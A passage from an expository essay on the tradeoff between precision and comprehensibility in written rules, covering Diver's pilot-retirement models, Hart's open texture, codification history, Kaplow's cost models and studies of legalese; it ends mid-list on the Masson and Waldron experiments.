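# Precision and Comprehensibility in Written Rules

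## What makes a rule precise and what makes it easy to follow

People want written rules, including statutes, agency regulations, contract terms and company codes of conduct, to be both precise and comprehensible. Roughly, a precise rule leaves little doubt about what it covers, and a comprehensible rule can be read and applied without much trouble by the people who must obey it. The two qualities often conflict. Around 1970, American courts were hearing complaints about both vagueness and rigidity. A state judge barred a liquor licensing board from turning down applicants until it wrote rules to elaborate on a bare "public interest" test, while a federal court told the Federal Communications Commission to consider exceptions to rules that it applied too rigidly. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, generally favoured more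 precision.

In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), Colin Diver argued that "precision" had to be defined more precisely before anyone could say how much of it a rule should have. His main example was the rule on when airline pilots must retire.

### Three ways to retire a pilot

Suppose a regulator wants pilots to stop flying once the expected harm from letting them continue (the chance of an accident multiplied by its consequences) exceeds the cost of finding and training replacements. Diver offered three ways to put that aim into words:

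- Model I: no commercial flying after a pilot's sixtieth birthday.
- Model II: no commercial flying for a pilot who poses an "unreasonable risk of an accident".
- Model III: no commercial flying for a pilot whose data match an entry in a set of tables. The tables list every disqualifying combination of age, experience, hours flown, height, weight, blood pressure, heart rate, eyesight and other measurements.

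Diver compared them on three dimensions. A rule has transparency when its words have well-defined meanings that its audience shares. It has accessibility when people can apply it to a concrete situation without much difficulty or effort. It has congruence when its results match the policy aim behind it. His scores come out roughly like this:

| Version | Transparency | Accessibility | Congruence |
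|---|---|---|---|
| I: age 60 | High | High | Low: grounds many fit pilots and may keep some unfit ones |
| II: unreasonable risk | Low | Doubtful: short text, hard judgment | High on paper, uncertain in use |
| III: tables | High | Low | Possibly high |

Model II is short and easy to remember, but applying it may take about as much work as reading the tables. To make what seems to be a single judgment, a pilot may have to think about his eyesight, his heart and his flying record, without any guidance on which values matter. Model II also seems closest to the regulator's aim, but only if readers take "unreasonable" to mean "costing society more than it saves". A doctor who regards any measurable decline as unreasonable would ground far more pilots than the regulator wanted.

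Even the low transparency score depends on who is reading, so nobody can score a rule's transparency from the text alone. Diver pointed out that Models I and II would be equally transparent if everyone in aviation came to understand "unreasonable risk of accident" as "older than 60", though he thought this implausible for pilots.

Model I was the actual rule, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted in 1959 while conceding that the available data did not show a specific age at which flying became hazardous. After years of opposition from the pilots' union, Congress ordered a medical study. The study panel reported in 1981 that there was "no convincing medical evidence" for age 60 or any other age, but it recommended keeping the rule because none of the medical or simulator tests it examined predicted loss of function well enough to replace age. The rule was therefore more precise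 than the evidence for it. The panel's finding also counts against Model III, whose congruence score is hypothetical, because nobody in 1981 could have filled in the tables reliably.

### Why the obvious repairs disappoint

The worst flaw of the age-60 rule is that it grounds healthy pilots, so a natural fix is to exempt those who are especially fit. Someone then has to define "especially fit", and Diver considered several options. "Reasonably healthy" brings back the vagueness of Model II. A test such as pressing 150 pounds and running five miles in 40 minutes is clear, but it has little to do with flying. A full medical definition is Model III again. The FAA had statutory power to grant exemptions in the public interest, but by the time Diver wrote, it had kept its rule clear by refusing every petition without a hearing, and the courts had upheld the refusals.

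The regulator could add to "unreasonable risk" a list of factors to consider, such as age, physical condition, alertness, skill and experience. This helps very little if the list doesn't define the factors or say how much weight each one gets, and adding those details makes the rule less congruent or harder to apply. For example, the Comptroller of the Currency, who charters national banks in the United States, used to publish five factors that he would investigate, including the "convenience and needs of the community". In 1976 he replaced them with a much longer list, mostly without weights. Four years later the staff of the Senate Banking Committee still complained that the standards were vague, citing the high rate of disagreement among the Comptroller's own reviewers.

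Diver concluded from examples that looking for a fourth version without such tradeoffs "seems hopeless". This is convincing for pilots and banks, where the right answer depends on many facts at once, but the examples don't show that every exception to every rule must fail in the same way.

### Putting numbers on the three dimensions

Diver also sketched an experiment in which a random sample of the people a rule addresses would apply it to a series of hypothetical cases. How often respondents agreed with one another would measure transparency. The average time they spent on an answer (or money, in a more realistic version) would measure accessibility. How often their answers matched the ones the rulemaker wanted would measure congruence. Diver did not run the experiment, and he warned that such measures would be "at best only expensive proxies" for the values behind them.

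The scores depend heavily on the choice of cases. If every hypothetical pilot is either a healthy 35 or a frail 90, "unreasonable risk" will look perfectly transparent. The measures also overlap. If 90% of readers give the author's answer to a yes-or-no case, two random readers agree with each other 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), so a rule with a high congruence score will also have a fairly high transparency score. But high transparency doesn't ensure high congruence. Under the age-60 rule, readers could agree about every pilot and still give the wrong answer, from the regulator's point of view, for each fit pilot of 61. As Diver described it, a more transparent rule may replace errors of misapplication, where readers misjudge what a vague rule requires, with errors of misspecification, where they correctly apply a line that is in the wrong place.

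A single round of questions would also miss some inconsistency in people's answers. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, which cites McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), people disagree about whether an elevator is a vehicle, and the same person does not always give the same answer.

### Rules, standards and the fit between them and their aims

Lawyers use the word "rule" in two senses. In the wide sense, which Diver uses, a rule is any form of words that expresses a policy. In the narrow sense, a rule is a command whose content the author fixes before anyone acts ("no faster than 100 km/h"). A standard is a command whose content a judge or official largely settles when applying it ("drive at a reasonable speed"). Model I is a rule in the narrow sense and Model II is a standard. Despite its length, Model III is also a rule in the narrow sense, because its tables settle each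 pilot's case in advance.

A rule is over-inclusive when it covers cases its aim gives no reason to cover, like the healthy pilot of 61. It is under-inclusive when it misses cases it should cover given its aim, like a pilot of 55 whose reactions have slowed badly. The age-60 rule has both faults, and changing the age reduces one but worsens the other. If the limit were 65, fewer fit pilots would lose their jobs, but more impaired ones would keep flying. Standards can also cover too much or too little when the people applying them misjudge a case.

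In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why some subjects suit rules much better than others. His explanation fits the pilot case well. The law can forbid killing outright, rather than require "due respect for human life", because hardly any accompanying circumstance changes our view of a killing. The exceptions, such as self-defence, are few and easy to identify. How much care people should take to avoid injuring others depends far more on the circumstances. Stopping, looking and listening at a road is normally little trouble, but the delay matters a great deal if the driver is taking a man who is bleeding to death to the hospital. Nobody can list all such combinations beforehand, so the law asks for "reasonable care" and leaves people to balance the risk of injury against the burden of precautions,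 subject to correction by a court. As a result, a person may learn what the standard required only after violating it.

On this account, exceptions work for homicide because one feature dominates, but they fail for pilots because fitness to fly depends on many interacting features.

### Vagueness, ambiguity, generality and gaps

Standards usually contain vague words, but some narrow rules do too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* reports wide agreement that a term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. "Unreasonable risk" is vague because a doctor could know every medical fact about a pilot with slightly raised blood pressure and an excellent record, and still not know whether the phrase applies.

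Wording is ambiguous, in the strict sense, when it has two or more distinct meanings. An exemption for "experienced pilots and engineers" might cover all engineers or only the experienced ones. A gap is a case the text does not cover, as when a rule requires two doctors to certify a pilot but has no provision for disagreement between them. "Interpretive ambiguity" is the broader term for any room reasonable readers have to apply the same text differently, whether it comes from vagueness, strict ambiguity, a gap or a conflict between provisions.

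Generality is different from vagueness and need not cause disagreement. David Lanius, in *Has Vagueness Really No Function in Law?*, defines a general expression as one that applies to a wide variety of cases. "Person" is general because it covers children, retirees, pianists and millionaires. The two properties are logically independent, although most ordinary words have both. "Anyone born before 1960", for example, is general but close to perfectly precise.

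Lanius also distinguishes possible borderline cases, which are endless for almost any word, from those that actually arise, which lawmakers want to reduce. He takes up the philosopher Roy Sorensen's distinction between relative borderline cases, which further inquiry can resolve, and absolute ones, which no inquiry can. A judge who sorts documents into relevant, irrelevant and unclear can shrink the unclear pile by investigating, but some documents may stay there whatever she finds out. Similarly, a better eye test helps when a pilot's vision is hard to measure, but not when everybody knows exactly how well the pilot sees and the risk is on the edge of "unreasonable".

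The strict distinction between ambiguity and vagueness is worth keeping because drafters remove them differently, although usage varies between fields (the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science classes vagueness as a form of ambiguity). A drafter can usually remove an ambiguity by picking the intended meaning and repeating a word. To remove vagueness, the drafter has to set a boundary, which will probably be over- or under-inclusive.

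### No vehicles in the park

The best-known example in this literature comes from Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*. A rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park plainly covers an automobile, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles or airplanes. Hart called the clear instances a "core of settled meaning" and the disputed ones a "penumbra". He argued that the core has to exist, since otherwise people couldn't use general words to tell each other how to behave. In the penumbra, the answer can't be deduced from the rule, so somebody must decide whether the new case is similar enough to the clear ones. Lon Fuller disagreed about the core, insisting that a rule's language alone never determines a legal outcome, according to the summary in Schauer (2008), *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*.

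The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* describes *Garner v Burr*, a 1951 English case about a law that made it an offence to use a "vehicle" without pneumatic tyres on a road. Lawrence Burr had put iron wheels on his chicken coop and towed it behind a tractor. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they thought a chicken coop was not a vehicle. The appeal court held that it was one for the purposes of the law, which aimed among other things to protect road surfaces. Everyone involved knew English well, and more skill with the language would not have settled the matter.

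In the 1961 chapter, Hart used "open texture" to mean the possibility that, for any general word, a case will arise that its author did not settle. The term comes from Friedrich Waismann's 1945 paper *Verifiability*, as Zeifert notes in *Rethinking Hart*. Even "sixtieth birthday" has a little open texture. If a pilot crosses the Pacific late on his birthday, it may already be the next day at his destination but still his birthday at the airport he left, and Model I does not specify which local time applies. Few real pilots will run into this, so the rule still counts as highly transparent.

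Hart's chapter argues that no rule can be detailed enough to escape open texture, and that we shouldn't want one that could, even as an ideal. Lawmakers are "men, not gods", so they can't foresee every combination of facts, and their own aims are therefore partly unsettled. A lawmaker who bans vehicles from a park has decided that quiet matters more than access for cars and buses. He has decided nothing about an electric toy car, because he never weighed a child's pleasure in it against a little noise. Defining "vehicle" as anything with wheels and a motor would make the wording more exact, but it would settle the toy car's case before he had considered it. Rules of interpretation reduce the uncertainty without eliminating it, since they too consist of general words that need interpreting.

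### What people ask for when they ask for precision

Soames (2010), in *What Vagueness and Inconsistency Tell Us About Interpretation*, tells a story about signing up for insurance at work. A benefits officer asked whether his two children were young enough for his policy. He replied that both were over 21, and the officer told him this was too vague, because cover could sometimes run until a child's 26th birthday. "Over 21" has about as sharp a boundary as any English phrase, but the answer left out information the officer needed.

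People who ask for a more precise rule can mean different things: exact wording that leaves few borderline cases, a more complete rule that settles more cases in advance, or a closer fit between the rule's results and its aim. Only some of these conflict with making the rule easy to follow.

Exactness does not by itself conflict with ease of use. Replacing "unreasonable risk" with "age 60" makes the pilot rule both more exact and easier to apply. But an exact rule can still fit its aim badly. Diver's extreme example, "no person with a surname ending in a vowel may be a pilot", is one that anyone can follow, but it has no connection with safety. Completeness is harder to combine with ease of use, because each case that the author settles separately usually adds text for readers to find and apply, which makes more work for them and for the author. Fit conflicts with ease of use when the aim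 depends on many facts, as it does for pilots, and much less when one feature dominates, as it does for killing. Model II can offer a good fit in a single sentence, but only by leaving the difficult judgements to whoever applies it. A regulator who insisted on exactness, completeness and fit together would be pushed towards Model III, which few pilots could easily apply to themselves.

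## Why closing gaps makes a rule longer, and when that pays

Rules tend to grow one hard case at a time. Suppose a park authority adopts the ban on vehicles, and an attendant turns away a woman in a powered wheelchair. Nobody wanted that, so the authority adds an exception for "mobility aids used by disabled persons". Then a man with a broken leg arrives on a hired scooter with a top speed of 15 km/h. It is unclear whether he counts as disabled, or whether such a fast scooter is a mobility aid. So the authority uses the definition of "disabled person" from the statute on disability benefits, and limits mobility aids to devices with a top speed of 8 km/h.

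The definition settles the scooter case, but visitors now have to consult two texts instead of one, and the park rule will change whenever the legislature amends the benefits statute. The speed limit also excludes a sturdy wheelchair that can reach 10 km/h, so the definition will soon need its own exception. Each addition resolves the case that prompted it but creates a new boundary, where the next hard case is likely to appear.

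Exceptions can also conflict. If the authority exempts maintenance trucks at any hour and delivery vans before 9 a.m., someone must decide whether a maintenance truck may make a delivery at noon. Ten exceptions have 45 pairs that might conflict (10 × 9 ÷ 2), and twenty have 190. Most pairs will never cause trouble, but a careful drafter has to check them all, and will often resolve an overlap by adding a cross-reference.

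In the 1970s, foreigners could not enter the United States to work unless the Secretary of Labor certified that no qualified domestic workers were available. In 1977 the Labor Department issued rules that described in great detail how an employer had to look for local workers first. According to guidelines published by the Administrative Conference of the United States, the new rules raised many questions of interpretation, employers complained that they were rigid and costly, and the department revised them in 1980. Officials also spent longer on each case, partly because the test had changed and partly because the rules were more complex.

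### How fast the cases multiply

A rule grows much faster when its drafter tries to settle every combination of facts in advance. Six yes-or-no factors give 64 combinations, ten give 1,024, and each further factor doubles the number. In the late 1960s the United States Parole Board worked from a list of 33 very general factors. If each had been a yes-or-no question, a complete table of outcomes would have needed about 8.6 billion entries.

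The worst case arises only when any factor can change the effect of any other. If one fact decides the outcome regardless of the others, as blindness does for a driver, half the table shrinks to a single line. A points system needs only one weight per factor, although it assumes that the factors don't interact. In 1971 the Parole Board adopted two indices, one for the severity of the offence and one for the chance of reoffending, and set a range of detention periods for each combination. In 1978 the Social Security Administration limited the combinations in another way, by arranging its test for disability benefits as five questions in sequence. The early questions settle easy cases on a single fact, and only the hardest cases reach a grid that combines physical capability, education, age and work experience.

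Both agencies gave something up to keep the text manageable. Parole officials could depart from the ranges, so some of the old discretion remained. The disability grid puts some claimants in the wrong class. The Administrative Conference of the United States thought this acceptable because the mistakes fall near the border between disabled and not disabled, though a claimant just on the wrong side of it still gets nothing.

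### The Prussian code and the French reply

Leaving gaps open does not necessarily keep the law short, since somebody else may fill them. Before the codes of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, much of continental Europe lived under a mixture of local custom and Roman law, most of it in Latin. Scholars had written commentary on commentary for centuries. According to Lücke's *The European Natural Law Codes*, the result was that legal advice was expensive and unreliable, and the outcomes of lawsuits were unpredictable.

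On 14 April 1780, Frederick the Great ordered his chancellor, Carmer, to produce a code in German that an ordinary Prussian subject could understand, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. The General Code for the Prussian States came into force in 1794, after Frederick's death. It had 19,194 sections, according to Hellwege's *Allgemeines Landrecht für die Preußischen Staaten (ALR)* (2012). In places, the drafters tried to solve each possible case and leave no room for interpretation. Hellwege's example is a series of 68 consecutive sections in the part on property.

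The total gives an exaggerated picture, because the code covered constitutional, criminal, commercial and feudal law as well as private law. Hellwege also considers it one-sided to call the whole code casuistic (written case by case). Some sections were quite abstract, and others were meant to educate, such as one that obliged healthy mothers to breastfeed. The introduction included rules on how to interpret statutes, so the drafters evidently expected some interpretation.

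Prussian courts read the code in the light of the Roman law it had repealed. The universities ignored it until 1819, and as late as 1887 the jurist Levin Goldschmidt observed that students usually left Prussian law schools without knowing the law in force. This was partly due to academic disdain for the code, so its fate is weak evidence about whether exhaustive drafting can work. But the law still depended on experts, even though the code was written for ordinary readers and tried to provide for everything.

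Many people in France similarly hoped that a few very precise texts on each subject would be enough for the Civil Code. The four commissioners who drafted it, Portalis, Tronchet and colleagues, replied in *Preliminary Address on the First Draft of the Civil Code*, which accompanied the draft they completed in January 1801, that "foreseeing all is a goal impossible to attain". A law stays as written while people keep doing new things, so any finished code immediately faces "thousands of unexpected questions". They thought no body of laws could anticipate every case and still be within reach of the humblest citizen. This argument applies directly to the Prussian code, though they did not mention it here.

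Portalis and his colleagues had also seen French courts send litigants to the legislature whenever the law was missing or obscure, under a maxim that judges must obey the laws and never interpret them. They objected that this caused disastrous delays and subjected the parties to laws made after their dispute began. They also argued that banning interpretation would require new laws every day, until their sheer number undermined respect for them.

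The commissioners' solution was for statutes to lay down general principles and for judges and scholars to work out the details. They admitted that this produces volumes of decisions and treatises, which critics called a maze, but replied that even the simplest code would be beyond some people and that a trained profession could guide them. This is a fair point about simple codes, but the solution moves the detail from the statute to the case law without reducing it. A citizen who wants to know where he stands may have as much to read as before, or may have to pay someone to read it. The commissioners made an exception for criminal law, where they insisted on specific provisions enacted before the act was committed.

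### Measuring complexity

A Belgian employers' federation complained that companies had to absorb 5,422 pages of new European directives, decisions and regulations between 2017 and 2022. Appermont (2025), in *A conceptual framework on legal complexity*, quotes this figure and asks whether page counts are a meaningful measure of complexity. In 1992, the legal scholar Peter Schuck proposed four components of complexity: how many rules there are and how much they cover, how technical they are, how many different bodies issue them, and how open they are to interpretation. Critics complained that nobody could measure these. More recently, researchers have used software to measure the nesting of provisions, the language of the text and the network of references between rules.

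Such figures can at least be checked, but they leave out who has to deal with the text. As Appermont points out, a long and convoluted rule may add little complexity in practice if the parties can contract out of it, or if it binds only a few well-informed companies. He proposes four indicators for the legal system as a whole (the number of rules, the number of authorities that issue them, how long rules last, and how consistent they are) and four for the individual rule, with examples from Belgian company law:

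| Indicator for a rule | Belgian example |
|---|---|
| Density: how much it spells out | Article 7:97, on deals between listed companies and related parties, takes almost 1,500 words |
| Accessibility: the language and expertise it demands | Article 2:8, on documents that companies must file, is full of technical terms |
| Connectedness: how far it depends on other rules | Article 2:57, on the cap on directors' liability, refers to 14 other provisions in five codes |
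| Determinacy: how precisely it settles cases | Article 2:51 tells directors to "properly perform" their tasks, without further guidance |

("Accessibility" is narrower here than in Diver's scheme, where it covers all the effort of applying a rule.)

Article 2:51 is easy to read but hard to apply. Replacing it with a list of what a director must do in every conceivable situation, which Appermont calls a seemingly impossible task, would make the law more determinate but also far denser. The list would probably need amending more often, making the system as a whole less stable. Appermont illustrates his indicators but doesn't score them or give a formula for adding them up. A reformer can use them to see what a change improves and what it makes worse, but not whether the law has become simpler overall.

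### Four kinds of cost

Economists approach the question by asking what extra precision costs and what it saves. Diver distinguished four effects, in a classification he based loosely on *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974) by Isaac Ehrlich and Richard Posner:

- Compliance. People obey more readily when they can tell what a rule requires and expect officials to enforce it. Past some point, however, extra detail can reduce compliance because people can't find the provision that applies to them.
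- Misfit. Misplaced lines and misapplied words both cause errors, and a misplaced line goes on causing them until someone amends the rule.
- Rulemaking. The author has to gather information and get the participants to agree. Exact lines bring disagreements into the open, which makes agreement harder, but they leave fewer questions to settle later.
- Application. Members of the public, officials and courts all spend time and money working out what the rule means for a particular case.

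The drawbacks that matter most in a rule vary by field. Diver expected clear rules for offences that are easy to conceal, such as overfishing or the unsafe transport of chemicals, because compliance matters most there. He expected flexible or intricate rules where mistakes do great harm, as with the death penalty. He also expected large legislatures to lean towards vague wording, since more people have to agree on it, and agencies with heavy caseloads to prefer clear rules. Of four agencies whose penalty standards he had studied, the Mine Safety and Health Administration had both the largest caseload and the clearest standard. This fits the theory, but four agencies are weak evidence.

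### How many cases make a rule worth writing

Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates how much detail the law contains from the timing that distinguishes rules from standards, two choices that people often run together. Rules can be subtler than standards. Tax codes, he notes, are far more detailed than anything a jury would produce if simply asked what a taxpayer ought to pay. For the choice of timing, his 1992 article *Rules Versus Standards* stressed how often a legal question comes up.

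Suppose a rule costs *R* to draft and *a* each time someone applies it, while a standard with the same eventual content costs *S* to draft and *b* to apply. Normally *R* is larger than *S*, because the author of a rule must investigate and decide everything beforehand, and *b* is larger than *a*, because under a standard people have to work out the answer each time. Over *n* cases the rule costs *R* + *an* in total and the standard costs *S* + *bn*. The rule is cheaper when

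*R* + *an* < *S* + *bn*,

which rearranges to

*n* > (*R* − *S*) / (*b* − *a*).

If *R* is 1,000,000, *S* is 100,000, *a* is 100 and *b* is 1,000, the threshold is 900,000 / 900, or 1,000 cases, where the rule and the standard each cost 1,100,000. With 200 cases, the standard costs 300,000 and the rule 1,020,000. With 50,000 cases, the standard costs 50.1 million and the rule 6 million. The count should include everyone who consults the law before acting, as well as the few who end up in court.

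The formula leaves out misfit. If the rule's errors cost 600 more per case than the standard's, the saving per case falls from 900 to 300 and the threshold rises to 3,000 cases. If they cost 900 more, no number of cases will justify the rule. The threshold also assumes that the rule lasts. An agency that must redo the work every five years needs 1,000 cases in each five-year period. Under a standard, early decisions may settle the question for later cases and lower *b*, which weakens the argument for drafting a rule.

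Some of the American examples fit this well. In 1980, 1.2 million people applied for Social Security disability benefits, and the Administrative Conference of the United States judged the move to detailed rules sound. Their complexity added little to the cost of applying them, because most claims involved only a few disputed issues. Applications for national bank charters were few and the procedure was informal, so the Conference saw little reason to write precise criteria.

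Parole is a more awkward case, because although there were plenty of decisions to make, the Board's old method was already very cheap and the guidelines did not make it cheaper. Since applying cost prisoners almost nothing, nearly all of them applied regardless of what the guidelines suggested. In the formula's terms, *b* − *a* was about zero, so no number of cases would have recovered the drafting costs. The Conference thought the main benefit might be that people saw the system as fairer, which it admitted was hard to quantify. Diver had written a report for the Conference, so these cases are not independent support for his theory. They also offer only judgements about which costs were high or low, with no figures to put into the formula.

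### Detail that nobody learns

So far, the calculation takes the amount of detail as given. Kaplow also summarises a model from his 1995 article on legal complexity, in which people learn a rule's details only if the benefit to them exceeds the cost of learning. If knowing a refinement is worth 30 to someone and learning it costs 50, that person will ignore it, and the refinement is wasted on them.

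To see where such numbers come from, suppose a company has waste that is equally likely to be harmless, with no fine for discharging it, or harmful, with a fine of 200. Discharging it would save the company 60. If the company doesn't know which type it has, the expected fine is 100, so it holds back and gains nothing. If it knew, it would discharge the waste only when it was harmless, for an expected gain of 30. Finding out would take a lawyer and a laboratory test costing 50, so the company won't pay for them.

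If the cost of finding out falls to 20, a company that would save only 20 still does not discharge its waste, because knowing the type is worth just 10 to it. A company that would save 190 discharges without checking, because the saving far exceeds the expected fine. Companies with savings between 40 and 160 find out which type they have and act accordingly. Kaplow describes these three groups, and only the middle one changes its behaviour because the law distinguishes between types of waste.

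Kaplow's example of complicated rules on which roads trucks may use to carry hazardous substances is a good argument against judging rules by how many people know them. Most drivers never carry such substances and will ignore the rules, but regular carriers will learn them, and they are the people whose choices matter. Heavy spending on compliance may mean that the rules are wasteful, or that many people have decisions to make that really do depend on the details. The European Commission plans to cut administrative burdens on businesses by 25%, and Appermont says the Commission expects this to save them €37.5 billion. That figure covers only the savings, and whether the cuts are worthwhile also depends on what the deleted provisions were achieving.

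The argument is weaker when details are expensive for the state to apply. Private parties can skip details that don't matter to them, but a court has to examine the distinction in every case that raises it, even if it affected no one's conduct. Kaplow notes that people may also misjudge what learning the details is worth, or may use them to get around the law. Where people report on themselves, as taxpayers do, some will study the details only to decide what to report.

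### What the cost models leave out

Nobody has good figures for most of these quantities. An agency can add up its drafting costs, but the cost of applying a rule is spread over thousands of people who don't report it. The cost of misfit depends on what would have happened under a different text, and usually only one version is in force at a time, so there is nothing to compare it with. Diver warned that generalisations about the best level of precision are "inherently suspect". The formulas are more useful for showing which facts would change the answer than for calculating it.

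Some reasons for precision don't depend on totals. A crime that people commit twice a year falls far below the 1,000-case threshold, yet the French commissioners would still have required a specific law in advance, because the state should not punish without warning. The models also identify the choice with the smallest total burden on society, which need not be the one a drafter prefers. A legislature bears *R* or *S* itself, in time and political trouble, while most of *b* falls on the public and the courts. It may therefore choose a vague standard even when a rule would save everyone else a great deal of money.

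Adding up costs also hides who bears them. Suppose a legal opinion on the hazardous-cargo rules costs 5,000. A haulage company that makes 500 such deliveries a year pays 10 per delivery, but a man with one truck who makes five pays 1,000 for each, and he may reasonably decide to guess instead. The detail can still pass the cost test if the large companies gain enough from it, even if only they can afford to know the law. Kaplow classes a law as more rule-like the more guidance people actually have before they act, whatever its wording. By that measure, the same text can be a rule for the haulage company and something close to a standard for the man with one truck, who may learn what it required only when an inspector stops him.

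## Is the wording or the content hard to understand?

Reading a rule is part of the work of applying it, and a badly written rule can take a lot of effort to read even if it settles only a few cases. There are two main explanations for why so many readers struggle with legal texts. The first is poor writing, including tangled sentences, archaic terms and strings of near-synonyms such as "let, allow and permit", which the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Legal language* lists among the faults of legalese. A drafter can remove these without changing what anyone has to do. The second is complex content. A rule with many conditions and technical concepts will be hard to understand in any style, and a drafter can make it easy only by changing the rule.

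If laws are hard to understand mostly because they are poorly written, rewriting can make them much easier without losing precision. If the main difficulty is their content, plain language will either disappoint readers or change the law while appearing to change only the wording.

### Taking a sentence apart

Recent research has concentrated on center-embedding, where a writer puts one clause inside another and so pushes apart words that belong together. Suppose a lease includes this sentence:

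> A tenant who keeps a pet, meaning any animal, other than a fish, that lives in the flat for more than seven days, without the landlord's written consent shall pay a penalty of 300.

After "a tenant", the reader has to wait 26 words to find out what the tenant must do. The definition of "pet" also interrupts the condition about consent. Moving the definition out gives:

> A tenant who keeps a pet without the landlord's written consent shall pay a penalty of 300. "Pet" means any animal, other than a fish, that lives in the flat for more than seven days.

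The gap is now nine words, but the rule is the same. The tenant still needs consent, and fish and short-stay animals still don't count. Readers cope much better with phrases added at the end than with phrases added in the middle. *Under What Conditions Can Recursion Be Learned?* gives the example "the dog on the sidewalk near the tree by the house". Adding phrases this way makes English only slightly harder to understand.

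A tenant whose sister's dog stays every weekend still can't tell from the rewrite whether the dog "lives" in the flat, or whether the seven days have to be consecutive.

Short sentences can also be hard to understand together. Suppose the lease continues: "Tenants may keep one cat. Ground-floor tenants may keep two. Tenants with a balcony need consent for a second cat." None of these sentences has a difficult word or a clause in the middle. But an upstairs tenant with a balcony may wonder whether she can have a second cat if the landlord agrees, or whether the last sentence only restricts ground-floor tenants. The landlord has to decide which he meant before better wording can settle the question.

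### How much people remember

*Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language* (Martínez, Mollica and Gibson, 2022) compared contracts with nine other genres of written and spoken English, using a corpus of about 10 million words. Contracts had much higher rates of center-embedded clauses, rare jargon, passive verbs and non-standard capitalization than the other genres. In two experiments with 184 participants in total, people recalled and understood excerpts with these features less well than excerpts without them. Center-embedding caused the most difficulty, according to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, but unnecessary jargon also contributed.

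For *Even lawyers do not like legalese* (2023), the same team gave the comprehension tasks to more than 100 lawyers. MIT News' *Even lawyers don't like legalese* reports roughly how much each group recalled:

| Readers | Original wording | Plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlawyers | 38% | 45–50% |
| Lawyers | 45% | More than 50% |

On this test, nonlawyers who read the plain version matched or slightly beat lawyers who read the original, so plain wording helped about as much as legal training. This is good evidence that wording matters, but weaker evidence of how much difficulty remains in the content. Nonlawyers failed to recall half or more of even the plain version. However, nobody remembers everything they read, and these figures include no ordinary prose for comparison. Recall is also only a rough guide to whether a tenant could use his lease, since he can usually reread it.

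Another group of more than 100 lawyers rated original and simplified contracts, and judged the simplified versions better overall, more acceptable to clients and equally enforceable. This is evidence against the idea that lawyers keep using legalese because they believe it is safer. The enforceability ratings are only predictions of what a court would do.

Adams Drafting, a website about contract drafting, has criticized this research. Its *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese* called the 2023 study misleading because of flaws in its design. *A Comparative Corpus Analysis Tells Us Nothing We Don't Already Know* more or less accepted the 2022 paper's finding that contracts are poorly written, but dismissed it as old news.

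### Why do people write like this?

The 2023 study did not settle why lawyers seemed to write in a style they disliked. The researchers had started with five explanations. Lawyers might not notice how hard their writing is for others, might copy old templates, might want to impress colleagues, might be protecting their fees, or might need complex language to convey complex information. The researchers thought their results ruled out every explanation except copying. Perhaps lawyers start from an old contract and insert each new condition into the middle of an existing sentence.

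In *Even Laypeople Use Legalese*, Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2024) tested this with 200 American adults recruited online. Each wrote eight short texts about crimes such as arson, bribery and drunk driving. Some were laws prohibiting the crime, and others were stories about someone who committed it. For half of the texts, the writers had all the details at the start. For the rest, they wrote a draft from only some of the details and then revised it to include the others.

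Center-embedding appeared in 48.1% of the sentences in laws and 5.8% of those in stories. Revising an earlier draft made no significant difference. The researchers concluded that people embed clauses because they expect laws to sound that way, much as they expect magic spells to rhyme, and called this the magic spell hypothesis. In a pilot, people rhymed in 58.8% of their sentences when writing spells and 1.8% when describing a fantastical event involving a spell.

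Crime stories are only loosely comparable to laws, since a storyteller doesn't have to state the conditions for guilt. In a further experiment, 80 people wrote laws and also described laws while playing tour guides who were warning foreign visitors. The gap was smaller but still large. Center-embedding appeared in 54.6% of sentences in the laws and 25.7% of those in the descriptions, even though the tour guides had no reason to sound official. MIT News' *MIT study explains why laws are written in an incomprehensible style* overstates the result by saying that participants did not use center-embedding in the descriptions.

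It seems fairly likely that convention explains some of the difference. But someone playing a lawmaker may also try harder to cover every condition, while a tour guide can reasonably leave one out. The instructions specified the conditions and the punishment in both roles, and the paper describes the two tasks as having "plausibly equivalent conceptual complexity". However, the analysis counted embedded clauses and did not score whether each text kept every condition. If the guides left some out, part of the gap comes from a difference in content.

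The result on revision is also limited, because a single revision by a layperson only weakly resembles a law firm editing the same template for 20 years, or a legislature adding exceptions one hard case at a time. Many of these clauses may still get into real documents through copying, even if people can write them without it.

### Earlier attempts at rewriting

In the 1970s, researchers began rewriting legal texts and testing the new versions on readers. *Are Clarity and Precision Compatible Aims in Legal Drafting?* (1998), an article in the *Singapore Journal of Legal Studies*, reviews several of these experiments.

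Charrow and Charrow (1979) read standard California jury instructions aloud to prospective jurors and asked them to paraphrase each one. Rewriting the instructions in plain English improved the paraphrases. Lawyers also rated how conceptually complex each instruction was, and participants did relatively better on the revised versions of those rated more complex. This is probably the best early evidence for the poor-writing explanation, because it goes against the idea that rewriting helps only with easy material. However, lawyers may have rated some instructions as complex partly because they were badly written. Paraphrasing an instruction accurately is also easier than applying it to the evidence in a trial.

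Davis (1977) simplified consumer credit contracts and found a significant increase in understanding. He changed the content as well as the language, removing clauses about defaults that almost never happened and some information that federal law required. He tested some of these changes separately and found that removing legalese helped more than removing information. Understanding improved by 43% among African-American participants and among people aged 18 to 21, but by only 2% among people with some graduate education.

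Masson and Waldron (1994) tried to find out which kinds of change help. They took a mortgage, a property sale agreement, a bank loan and a lease renewal, and produced three successive revisions of each:

- They removed or replaced legalistic terms such as "hereinafter".
- They then shortened sentences, replaced difficult words and addressed the reader as "you".
- Finally, they defined the specialised legal terms that were left.

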